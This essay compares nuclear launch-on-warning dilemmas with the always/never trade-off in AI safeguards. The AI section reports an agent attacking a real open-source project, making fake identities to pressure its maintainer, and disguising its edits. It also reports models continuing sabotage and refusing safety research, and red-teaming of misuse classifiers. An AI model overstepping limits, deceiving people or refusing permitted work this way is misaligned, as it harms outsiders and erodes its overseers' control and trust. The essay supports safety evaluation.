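On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American air defense headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. The training tape mentioned earlier had fed a simulated attack into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and identified the alarm as false after about six minutes. A check of that length would have left more than 20 minutes before impact in a real attack from Soviet silos, but possibly no time in an attack from submarines close to the coast.

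On June 3, 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts, and the sensors had detected no missiles. Engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent chip, which had put false missile counts into routine messages that should have contained zeros. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later. If the first two missiles had been real and launched close to the coast, they could have landed within about six minutes.

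On September 26, 1983, new Soviet warning satellites reported five American missiles, apparently because they mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of rocket motors. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to decide what to tell his superiors before ground radars could confirm or rule out an attack. He thought five missiles were too few for a surprise attack, and he did not fully trust the new system. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), the system gave its highest level of confidence, but Petrov put the odds of an attack at 50-50 and reported a malfunction. He later said that 23 minutes passed before he was sure nothing had happened. An American missile needed about 30 minutes to arrive, so a leader who had waited for the same certainty would have had too little time left to launch.

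In the American cases, a computer fault could put the same false attack on several screens, however many sensors fed the computers. Officers could quickly check the warning against sensors that the fault had not affected. Petrov could not make such a check in time and relied on his judgment. Another officer with the same screen might have reported an attack, although Soviet leaders would still have had to order a launch.

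### The case for keeping the option

Supporters valued launch on warning mainly because it might deter an attack and so never have to be used. Harold Brown, a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense, argued in 1970 that the ability to launch on warning would make an attack on the silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. An enemy would have to expect its warheads to land on empty silos. Frank Perez, a State Department analyst, added that the president would have an alternative to riding out the attack and responding with whatever survived.

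The United States could threaten to launch on warning without promising to do so. RAND's analysts wanted it to develop the ability to launch quickly but not to declare a policy of doing so. They thought protecting the silo missiles was not worth a commitment that could start a nuclear war by accident. In a 1981 directive, Reagan likewise ruled out relying on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but he wanted to keep Soviet planners uncertain about how the United States would respond.

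The Air Force once planned to make the threat more believable by launching a Minuteman from California in response to a satellite warning. The Pentagon canceled the demonstration, perhaps because it would have been too controversial.

The argument for an unused option is sound as far as deterrence goes. A small chance that the silos will be empty may be enough to discourage an attack meant to destroy the missiles in them. But to keep the option, a government must keep missiles ready, train crews to fire within minutes and prepare the president to decide just as quickly. These all raise the risk from a false alarm, even if the official policy is to wait.

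The benefit also depends on which forces would survive an attack. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger pointed out in 1975 that the United States could retaliate with submarines and bombers, so an attack on the silos alone would not disarm it. Brown, as Secretary of Defense, accepted launch under attack as an interim measure to strengthen deterrence, not as a substitute for making the missiles harder to destroy.

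### Criticism from inside

Lieutenant Colonel William Odom, a military adviser on President Carter's White House staff, objected to the new option in a memorandum in the fall of 1979, a few weeks before the training-tape alarm. He wrote that American warning equipment was "just not good enough" to establish that an attack on the silo missiles had begun. He also thought the planned strike would achieve little, because its main targets were Soviet silos that would already be empty. If the president then ordered a larger attack, the explosions from the first strike could destroy many of the American warheads that followed.

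Odom wanted the option removed from the war plan. The National Security Archive thinks his memorandum probably did not go beyond Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser. The November alarm partly supported Odom's position, since the warning system reported an attack that wasn't happening. But it also showed that officers could use satellites and radars to correct the system's mistakes.

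Pentagon analysts had raised a different objection in 1978. They wrote that a president might be able to decide on retaliation within a few minutes, but that no policy should require him to. He and his possible successors would also need to know the warning system thoroughly, and authority would have to pass quickly to someone else if communications with him failed.

General Lee Butler, who commanded the American strategic forces at the end of the Cold War, said that military planners never accepted the official policy assumption that the country could absorb a first wave of attacks. In an interview that Blair quotes, he said that they built a system that, contrary to policy, "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch". Butler had run the organization he was criticizing, so his account is good evidence of how its planners worked, though not of what a president would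 have done.

Blair went further and argued that planners had effectively taken away the president's ability to wait. He thought the real weakness was the command system, because an attack on the leaders or their communications might have left even surviving submarines without an order. Both sides had considered other remedies, including advance permission for commanders, but he thought doubts about all of them had made each government too ready to strike first in a crisis.

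If Blair was right, submarines alone did not make it safe to wait, because a government also needed leaders and communications that could survive an attack. Protecting them would have strengthened the ability to retaliate and reduced the pressure to act on a warning. The Reagan administration spent heavily on the command system, partly because of the poor results of the 1981 study, but it kept the option to launch under attack.

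According to Blair, Pentagon investigators found in the 1990s that hackers could take over a radio transmitter used to send launch orders to submarines. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would no longer immediately obey an order that arrived without warning. The Air Force did not make the same change for Minuteman crews, because a surprise attack could destroy their missiles in the silos if they delayed.

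### Lengthening the time to launch

De-alerting means making a reversible change to a weapon so that it takes longer to fire. Crews could remove warheads or guidance parts from missiles and store them elsewhere, or pile heavy barriers on silo lids. If restoring the missiles took a day, no president could fire them on a 15-minute warning, and officials would have time to discover that an alarm was false. President George H. W. Bush set a precedent in 1991 when he took bombers off alert.

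The 1994 agreement between Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries did much less. Blair wrote that it "added not a single second to the launch procedures". Horowitz and colleagues write that either side could restore its wartime targets in about ten seconds, and that a Russian missile launched without a flight plan would reportedly switch back to its wartime target automatically.

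Opponents of de-alerting worry that in a crisis both sides could race to restore their missiles, which would not happen if the missiles were always ready. Suppose that both sides need 24 hours to do this, and one starts six hours before the other. For six hours, only that side has missiles ready to fire. Each side might start early for fear of being second, and each could mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack.

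The objection is serious, but it is strongest if de-alerting leaves a country unable to retaliate. A government that removed parts only from silo missiles and kept submarines at sea would lose much less if the other side returned its missiles to alert first. The two sides could also choose changes that satellites or inspectors can check and that both would need about the same time to reverse. These measures would not remove the danger of a race to re-alert, but that danger would arise only in a crisis, whereas a false alarm can happen on any day.

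A government could instead keep the missiles ready but stop planning and training to fire them before a nuclear explosion confirms an attack. Nobody would need to restore any hardware, so there would be no race to do so. But an opponent could not verify the change, and a frightened president could ignore it.

George W. Bush warned during his election campaign that high alert created "unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorized launch". President Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack. Both kept the posture. The National Security Archive suggests they may have done so to avoid a conflict with the Pentagon.

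### Readiness after New START

In 2014, Blair estimated that American and Russian crews could fire hundreds of land-based missiles within two minutes of an order and hundreds more from submarines within 12 minutes. Neither government has since announced that it has given up rapid launch.

Russia's position is less well documented. American intelligence in the late 1970s suggested that up to 70 percent of Soviet intercontinental missiles could be ready to launch in about three minutes. Blair thought that launch on warning later became central to Soviet and Russian plans, and remarks by President Putin in 2018 strongly suggest that Russia would launch on warning of an attack. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, disputes that the Soviet Union had a launch-on-warning posture. The ability to launch within three minutes does not prove a policy of launching on warning, because a force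 that ready can still have orders to wait.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired on February 5, 2026. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) reports that this left the two largest arsenals without limits for the first time in more than half a century. The treaty limited the number of weapons, not how quickly crews could fire them, so its end did not itself shorten anyone's time to decide. But if either side deploys more warheads, the other's silos become easier to destroy, which strengthens the argument for launching on warning. De-alerting would also be harder to negotiate without working inspections.

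The United States and Russia reportedly had an informal understanding at first to avoid drastic steps for six months, which Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed on their podcast in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the Russian newspaper that the two governments were not holding talks. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said negotiations should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp (2026) in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

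On November 19, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The dialogue could cover alert levels, but the promise has not changed them so far.

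### Automated warning

Warning systems have always relied on automation because nobody could watch all the sensor data unaided. Horowitz and colleagues applied the always/never dilemma to decisions about further automation. They argue that governments confident of surviving a first strike have little reason to accept its risks, while governments that fear losing their weapons may accept automation that speeds up their response, even if it makes accidents more likely.

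According to former Soviet officers, Soviet leaders could switch on a system called Perimeter in a crisis. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the military's General Staff, it would wait between 15 minutes and an hour, then pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. The officers could send up rockets that broadcast launch codes to the missile silos. Accounts differ on how automatic the system was and whether it entered service.

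Perimeter would have helped meet the always requirement, but it was also meant to make Soviet leaders less likely to act on a false alarm. If they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they could wait before responding to a warning. The Soviet Union kept the system secret, which makes sense if the aim was to reassure Soviet leaders more than to deter the United States. However, a false reading combined with a communications failure could have given a few officers the power to start a nuclear war.

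Automation can also mislead people who make the final decision. In 2003, American crews operating Patriot air defense missiles shot down two friendly aircraft after trusting incorrect signals from their radar systems. Researchers call this automation bias. Horowitz and colleagues note that Petrov's screen displayed "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellite had detected only a flash. Displaying "flash" would have left the interpretation to Petrov, but he would have needed more time.

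Artificial intelligence might reduce false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It was meant to reject false missile tracks by examining an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare a suspected launch with the heat patterns of known missiles or detect a faulty sensor. Agahi warns that such systems may lack the political and military context needed to tell whether a launch is a threat.

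In the earlier example, software that removed nine false alarms in ten would raise the chance that a single sensor's alarm meant an attack from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent. About 99 alarms in 100 would still be false. And if one program combined the data from every sensor, a mistake in that program could defeat all the sensors at once, as the computer faults of 1979 and 1980 did.

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019) that AI should not be used in nuclear command at all. She credits the safety record so far to conservative design, including simple mechanical devices whose behavior engineers could establish with great confidence. She thinks nobody can establish AI's behavior with the same confidence, and that designers should use as little software as possible where hardware would work.

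Her main reason is that complex systems can fail when every part works as specified. For example, a Navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft ahead and fired what he thought was a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's path, so the software selected a missile in a better position, which was live. A study of the American missile defense system before deployment found similar problems. A command intended for a simulator could reach a live launcher during a brief interval, and messages to enable and then disable firing could arrive in the wrong order.

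The large gains in AI capability since 2019 do not answer Leveson's objection, which is about proving that a warning system works. There are no data from a real nuclear attack on which to train or test such a system, so its performance in one could only be inferred. Her argument is strongest for systems that could launch a weapon or report an attack to a president, and weaker for software that helps operators find a broken sensor, provided they can still see the original data.

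Governments have so far agreed mainly that humans should make launch decisions. According to AI Frontiers, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch. Section 1638 of the US defense act for fiscal year 2025 also calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reported that in December 2026 the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons urged every nuclear-armed state to ensure human control.

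AI Frontiers considers these promises easy to make because no political leader wants to hand such a decision to a machine. That is probably true of the final order, but Perimeter suggests that a frightened government may automate the steps before it. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for turning the principle of human control into operational safeguards. The Patriot systems also had humans in the loop, but to exercise real control, a president would need evidence from more than one software system and time to question a warning.

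## How other nuclear states balance the two demands

Perimeter was one answer to the fear that leaders might die before they could order retaliation. Other governments have relied mostly on people, so they have to decide which officers to give the ability to fire, and when.

Feaver distinguished two basic arrangements. Under assertive command, political leaders control both the decision to use nuclear weapons and the means of firing them, so nobody can fire if the leaders are killed or cut off. Under delegative command, officers in the field can fire their weapons without further help from the center, even without orders.

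In *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (1992), Feaver tried to predict whether leaders of new nuclear states would delegate control of their weapons to the military. Reliable data were scarce, so he reasoned from general principles. He expected delegation where leaders thought they might have to fire quickly, because war seemed likely, warning times were short, or an enemy could easily destroy their weapons or command posts. He also expected it where the armed forces were strong and independent but stayed out of politics. He expected leaders to keep control themselves where officers had a history of coups or politicians used extraordinary measures to control them.

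### When leaders hand over the ability to fire

Narang used these two categories in his own work but later found them too rigid, because a force may be under tight control in peacetime and very loose control a few days into a war. He saw timing as the main difference between nuclear states. He also distinguished the ability to fire from the authority to fire, because a crew may be able to fire without being allowed to.

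Arceneaux (2019), in *Beyond the Rubicon*, used the timing of the handover to define three types of control:

- **Delegative control:** commanders can fire their weapons even in peacetime, usually with few or no coded locks in the way.
- **Conditional control:** leaders keep control in peacetime but give commanders the ability to fire early in a crisis.
- **Assertive control:** leaders keep that ability until late in a crisis, perhaps until after an enemy has used nuclear weapons.

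Conditional control is riskier than it looks because the handover itself is dangerous. An enemy may mistake it for preparation to attack, as with returning missiles to alert. Officers also gain influence over nuclear operations just when political leaders may be trying to calm the crisis. Units that have rarely handled complete weapons suddenly have to keep them safe.

Nuclear states can be compared by whether they keep warheads on their missiles in peacetime, who has the means to fire them, and what happens if the leaders die.

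| State | Warheads on missiles in peacetime? | Who has the means to fire? | If the leaders die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes, on submarines at sea | The submarine's crew | The commander follows a letter from the prime minister |
| Russia | Yes on long-range missiles, but shorter-range warheads are mostly in storage | Crews, once they receive codes from the center (probable) | Perimeter might let duty officers order a launch (former officers' accounts) |
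| Pakistan | Probably not | Central military leaders, then field units early in a crisis (inferred) | Units with assembled weapons could still fire (inferred) |
| India | Traditionally not, but newer missiles allow it | Crews, once they receive codes from the center (probable) | Authority passes along a planned line of succession |
| China | Traditionally not, but probably yes in some new silos | Missile units, once the center releases warheads or codes (partly inferred) | The force might be unable to fire (inferred) |

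Governments keep most of these arrangements secret. Narang admits that he and other analysts have often inferred a country's command system from its broader nuclear strategy.

### Britain and Russia

Britain has always let its forces hold usable weapons in peacetime, according to a chapter by Arceneaux and Feaver in Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022). In the 1950s and 1960s, the Royal Air Force had custody of all the parts of its bombs, which had no electronic locks. Its chief could send the bombers to a holding area, or prepare them for a strike, without civilian direction.

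Submarines took over the main role in 1969. A crew on patrol has the missiles, the warheads and all the information needed to launch, much as American crews did until 1997. Each new prime minister writes a "letter of last resort", which is kept in a safe on every missile submarine and tells the commander what to do if an attack has cut off the political leadership. The crew can already fire, so the letter supplies only the authority. The commander can carry out the prime minister's decision even after the prime minister is dead, but must first judge correctly that the government is gone and not just out of contact.

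Britain does not aim its missiles at targets in peacetime, and preparing to fire could take days. But the crew carries the targeting information, so this delay is a matter of policy and would not physically stop a launch.

Feaver's theory explains part of the British system, because the armed forces are independent and have stayed out of politics. It does not explain why the system survived the collapse of the Soviet Union, which removed most of the need to fire quickly. To explain that, Arceneaux and Feaver point to bureaucratic habit and the military's long influence over nuclear planning, including its successful resistance to coded locks.

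Russia is harder to classify. In his 2023 paper, Arceneaux called its system conditional. The president, defense minister and chief of the General Staff must act together to authorize use. In a crisis, warheads would move from 12 central storage sites to bases with missiles and aircraft, and commanders would probably remove the coded locks. Arceneaux also writes that Russia keeps warheads off its ballistic missiles in peacetime. That is plausible for shorter-range missiles but hard to reconcile with the long-range force, which Blair thought could launch hundreds of missiles within minutes. Russia therefore seems to use different arrangements for different weapons, and Narang suggests India may too.

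Like the British letter, Perimeter was designed in advance for the possibility that the leaders would be killed. A British commander has the means to fire at any time, but Perimeter's officers were to get the means to order a launch only after an attack had cut off the central command. Accounts differ on whether the system entered service, but the head of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper in 2011 that it was still on duty.

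### Pakistan and India

Pakistan fears that the larger Indian army could overrun its territory, so it threatens to use nuclear weapons first, including short-range Nasr missiles on the battlefield. In peacetime, it appears to keep warheads off its missiles, and probably keeps the nuclear cores apart from the detonators. The prime minister formally chairs the National Command Authority, but a military body, the Strategic Plans Division, controls the weapons in practice. Pakistan has its own coded locks, though technical teams at the bases can probably bypass them.

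These precautions would be hard to maintain in a war. Narang argues that once Nasr batteries leave their bases, their crews must be able to fire even if India cuts their communications, because otherwise the threat would not deter an invasion. Pakistan might then have ten "red lines" instead of one, each depending on a different brigadier's judgment of whether the country was about to fall. This argument is a hypothesis based on Pakistan's strategy and statements by former officers, and nobody outside Pakistan has seen control handed to crews in this way. Public accounts do not establish whether Pakistan assembled any warheads during the four days of fighting with India in May 2025, so that conflict did not settle the matter.

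Pakistan's rules for replacing its leaders also favor the military. *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (Arceneaux, 2015) cites a legal provision that let the country's top military officer take over the National Command Authority if civilian leaders were "incapacitated or compromised". A constitutional amendment in November 2025 abolished that officer's post and created the post of commander of strategic forces, whose holder must come from the army.

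India developed the opposite system, in which civilians excluded the armed forces from most nuclear decisions and divided custody of the weapons. At least until the mid-2000s, the Department of Atomic Energy held the nuclear cores, a defense research agency held the other warhead parts, and the military held the missiles and aircraft. These groups needed the prime minister's approval to assemble a weapon. India has also prepared shelters for its leaders and decided who would take over if they died.

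Newer Indian missiles make divided custody harder. They come in canisters, sealed tubes that protect and launch the missile, and crews can store them with the warheads already fitted. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which tracks nuclear arsenals, wrote in 2025 that these missiles might carry warheads in peacetime once they entered service. A submarine on a nuclear patrol also has to carry complete weapons.

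The United States went through a similar change in the 1950s, when sealed weapons replaced bombs with removable cores. A government that no longer keeps the parts separate has to rely more on locks and codes. India probably has them, but the evidence is limited. Arceneaux wrote in 2015 that Indian weapons needed two codes entered at once, but in a later chapter he and Feaver wrote only that coded locks are likely.

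The 2015 paper also tested Feaver's predictions on India and Pakistan and found the opposite of what he predicted about civil-military relations. India had never had a coup but kept tight control, while Pakistan had a history of coups and a more delegative system. However, Feaver's prediction was about armed forces that were both apolitical and independent, and India's had little independence in nuclear matters. In Pakistan, the army largely controlled the weapons itself, so there was no strong civilian leadership to withhold them from the army. The two countries are therefore a poor test of how far civilian leaders trust their officers.

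Arceneaux also concluded in 2015 that the need to fire quickly explained little of the difference between Indian and Pakistani command, because the two countries share a border and each faces a stronger rival. But Pakistan has much less territory to lose before an invasion threatens its survival. He later gave this difference more weight, counting a nearby enemy with stronger conventional forces as one of three main influences on command. The other two are domestic threats to the regime and the military's independence.

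### China's move toward readiness

For decades, China accepted a greater risk of being unable to retaliate than the other major nuclear powers. It stored its warheads separately from its missiles, in a central depot and a few smaller sites. A political officer oversaw the warheads and could release them to missile units only on orders from the top leadership. Crews practiced fitting warheads under the conditions they would face after a nuclear attack. This fit China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, since a country that plans only to retaliate can wait to arm its missiles. But retaliation also required the leaders and their communications to survive the attack, and exercises could not prove that they would.

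That system is changing. In 2021, satellite images revealed about 300 new missile silos under construction in three fields. The Stockholm institute estimated in 2024 that China might be keeping a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime for the first time. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on the Chinese military estimated that more than 100 of the new silos held missiles. It also described satellites and radars for an "early warning counterstrike", China's version of launch on warning. These are outside estimates, and China still officially promises not to strike first.

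A missile that must launch from its silo within minutes needs its warhead already fitted, so China cannot keep these missiles ready while storing their warheads in a distant depot. But it could still keep central control by withholding the launch codes, as the United States has done with Minuteman since 1977. China may therefore be able to respond much faster without giving officers any more freedom to act alone. The main new danger would then be a false alarm that persuades its leaders to fire. The three types of control do not capture this gain in speed well, because they describe only when officers become able to fire.

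### Are small arsenals easier to control?

In 1997 the political scientist Jordan Seng argued that countries with few nuclear weapons might control them more easily than the superpowers had. As Arceneaux's dissertation summarizes the argument, a small arsenal is simpler to manage, and even basic concealment can keep an enemy from being sure of destroying all of it. Leaders who expect some weapons to survive have less reason to give field commanders the authority to fire them.

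Feaver replied the same year that leaders would not so readily trust hiding their weapons to protect them. Israel and the United States had both attacked Iraq, and a government that could lose its whole arsenal in one strike might well give lower commanders the ability to fire. He also expected new nuclear states to have technical trouble building command systems. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether leaders believe a few hidden weapons would survive an attack, since that belief would let them keep tight control.

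South Africa, which built six bombs in the 1980s and then dismantled them, comes closest to Seng's ideal. It stored each bomb in two halves in separate vaults, and officials from three organizations had to cooperate to assemble one. Narang explains that South Africa planned to reveal or test a bomb if it was losing a war, to bring in the United States. It did not need weapons that could strike within minutes, so it gave up little by controlling them tightly.

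China and India are harder to explain with Feaver's theory. Both faced nuclear-armed enemies and had forces that might not have survived a first strike, yet both kept tight control for decades. In their 2022 chapter, Arceneaux and Feaver partly retreated from Feaver's earlier view, finding that nuclear threats were at best a weak explanation for how these smaller nuclear powers arranged command. The threat of conventional invasion explained more. France during the Cold War, Pakistan and North Korea all faced that threat, and all seem to have let commanders fire in peacetime or early in a crisis.

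North Korea fits Feaver's argument best. It has a small arsenal, a much stronger enemy and probably poor communications. Its 2022 law calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. Nobody outside the country knows how officers would carry this out.

Britain fits neither argument, since its arsenal is small and well hidden at sea, but it lets its crews hold usable weapons at all times. Together these cases suggest that an arsenal's size matters less than its purpose, because weapons meant to stop an invading army must be usable earlier than weapons meant only for retaliation. But this reasoning may be partly circular, because analysts have often inferred a country's command system from its strategy.

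Recent changes support Feaver's argument more than the earlier record did. China and India both seem to be moving toward keeping warheads fitted to missiles, and a likely reason is that they fear losing their weapons in an enemy's first strike. But China's arsenal is also growing quickly, so its greater readiness is not good evidence about small arsenals.

Arceneaux and Feaver count it in the optimists' favor that none of these countries has had an accidental or unauthorized nuclear use. This is weak evidence that small arsenals are safer, because the United States and the Soviet Union had none either, despite keeping thousands of weapons on alert.

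## The same two demands on an AI model

Companies that build AI models face a problem with the same structure. A model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT should always do legitimate work well, and it should never give dangerous help or act beyond its authority. Steps that help meet one demand can make the other harder to meet. If a developer trains a model to refuse questions about poisons, the model becomes less useful to pharmacists as well as to murderers.

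The comparison is about the structure of the two problems and not their stakes, since most model errors are minor, such as a wrong date or a refused recipe. After Claude models gained access to real computer systems during four cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million other records that showed signs of internet access. The review found no other incidents as severe, but the reviewer was itself a model and may have missed some.

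Unlike nuclear weapons, AI models are also in use all day. Failures to work on command rarely show up in a peacetime arsenal, but an AI developer can count both refused work and harmful answers. This makes it easier to check whether a safeguard for a model helps meet one demand at the expense of the other.

### A misuse filter as a threshold

A common safeguard is a classifier, a program that scores how likely each request or answer is to be dangerous. The developer sets a threshold and blocks everything that scores above it. A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, an error called over-refusal.

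Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful:

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 0.1% | 10 | About 1,000 |
| Low | 99% | 1% | 1 | About 10,000 |

With the lower threshold, the model refuses nine more harmful requests and about 9,000 more harmless ones, or about 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. That would be a bad tradeoff if the nine people wanted help writing insults, but probably a good one if they wanted help making a weapon that could kill thousands.

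Most requests a filter blocks are harmless, for the same reason that most missile warnings are false. The harmless share is about 92 percent at the high threshold and 99 percent at the low one.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce both. Given 100 harmful requests and about a million harmless ones, a classifier that caught 99 percent of the harmful requests and blocked 0.1 percent of the harmless ones would let one harmful request through and refuse about 1,000 harmless ones.

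### Whether better filters improved both sides

Anthropic's researchers described such a filter in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, and had a language model generate training examples from it. One classifier checked the user's request and another checked the answer as the model wrote it.

People hired to attack an early version spent an estimated 3,000 hours on it. None found a single method that made the model answer most of the forbidden questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. But this version refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so the researchers built a more practical one. Its classifiers cut the success rate of machine-written attacks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also raised the refusal rate in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased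 computation by 23.7 percent.

The next generation, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), works in two stages. A test of the model's internal activity, which takes very little computing power, screens every exchange. Only suspicious exchanges go to a larger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, so a false alarm in the first stage usually leads to a second check rather than a refusal. The system refused 0.05 percent of production traffic and needed about a fortieth of the computing power of a large classifier that examined every exchange. Testers attacked it for 1,700 hours with about 198,000 queries and found one high-risk vulnerability.

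Requiring two checks to agree before blocking a request would normally let more harmful ones through, just as requiring two sensors to agree misses more attacks. The researchers offset this by giving the classifiers better information. The new system reads a question and its answer together instead of separately, as the old one did.

Anthropic tested both systems itself, and the attacks differed, so the 4.4 percent and the one in 198,000 are not comparable. The refusal figures are easier to compare because both come from real traffic, although some of the blocked requests were presumably harmful. Better design clearly reduced refusals and the computation needed, probably without weakening the protection.

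An average over all traffic can hide a larger burden on some users. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has strict safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, has looser ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that Fable's cybersecurity filters will "continue to block some benign or borderline uses" because the company chose a wider safety margin for a more capable model. These filters block fewer harmless requests than its predecessor's did at launch, but they trigger more often than those on Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

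Since the two forms are otherwise identical, the gap between their scores measures how much the safeguards reduce performance. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and that the affected tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. When the safeguards trigger, they can pass the work to a different model. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests was against this fallback model, so the safeguard seems to have introduced a new weakness.

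Over-refusal can also obstruct work on safety. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models frequently refused to help with the research.

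Later tests by UK AISI found that two newer models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, refused such work substantially less often and did not start any sabotage. But when the testers had a model take over work in which sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it about twice as often as the earlier Opus 4.6. These results show why a developer needs to measure both refusals and sabotage after every change, though they do not show that training against refusals caused the increase in continued sabotage.

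### Guessing and abstaining

A model that does not know an answer can guess, which may mislead the user, or abstain, which may withhold an answer that would have been right. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, designed a set of factual questions to measure how models handle this choice. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and abstaining scores zero. Under this rule, a model should answer only if it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. Ten guesses, each with a 40 percent chance of being right, would on average gain four points and lose six.

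The firm also reports how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of abstaining, on the questions it does not answer correctly. In tests by Artificial Analysis in fall 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers to 59 percent of these questions and Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 4 percent. If each model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, Astra would get about 24 wrong and Argon one or two.

These rates alone do not show whether Argon's caution leads it to withhold answers it would have gotten right, because a model can achieve a low rate by abstaining whenever a question is hard. In an earlier round by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model too small to store many facts, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent.

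The leaders in that round suggest a trade-off between getting more answers right and making fewer mistakes. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67 percent, and an overall score of 43. It must have answered about 24 percent of the questions wrongly and abstained on about 9 percent, so it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on roughly seven in ten of the questions it could not answer correctly. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 44 with fewer correct answers, so it must have made fewer mistakes. Users might prefer Fable if they can easily check its answers and Astra if they can't.

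The trade-off isn't fixed, because a model that better estimates its own chance of being right can withhold answers that are mostly wrong. Google's models have changed a lot in this respect. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that the older Gemini 3 Pro led the first edition of the test because of its accuracy, although it still guessed often.

### The July 2026 incident

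An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, running programs and often using the internet. It can therefore break the never requirement through its actions as well as its answers.

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well seven models could carry out cyberattacks. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute ran the test 122 times with internet access and with the developers' cybersecurity filters off, to measure the models' full abilities. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

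In the worst case, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the test, and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the change, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the agent kept trying until it reached its text limit and the run ended.

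Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the company's general-release models have the filters that the institute had turned off. The agent already had permission to use the internet, so it did not break out of its test environment. With internet access and no filters, little besides the model's training could keep the agent from reaching the maintainer.

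Mistakes in the test also contributed, as some instructions accidentally put the network needed for the solution off-limits. In 7 of 10 such runs, according to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route. But UK AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

Nine runs in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

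### What the replays found

In October the institute published a longer investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replayed the attack from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their working record with a summary, and the researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. A simulator then produced the responses to the agent's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

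With about four added pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 usually recognized, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 pieces of evidence. The original instructions had not specifically forbidden deceiving people or using the open internet in this way. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in 3 of 25 samples. That is still a lot of failures for a direct order, but the explicit prohibition worked far better than facts from which the model should have inferred one.

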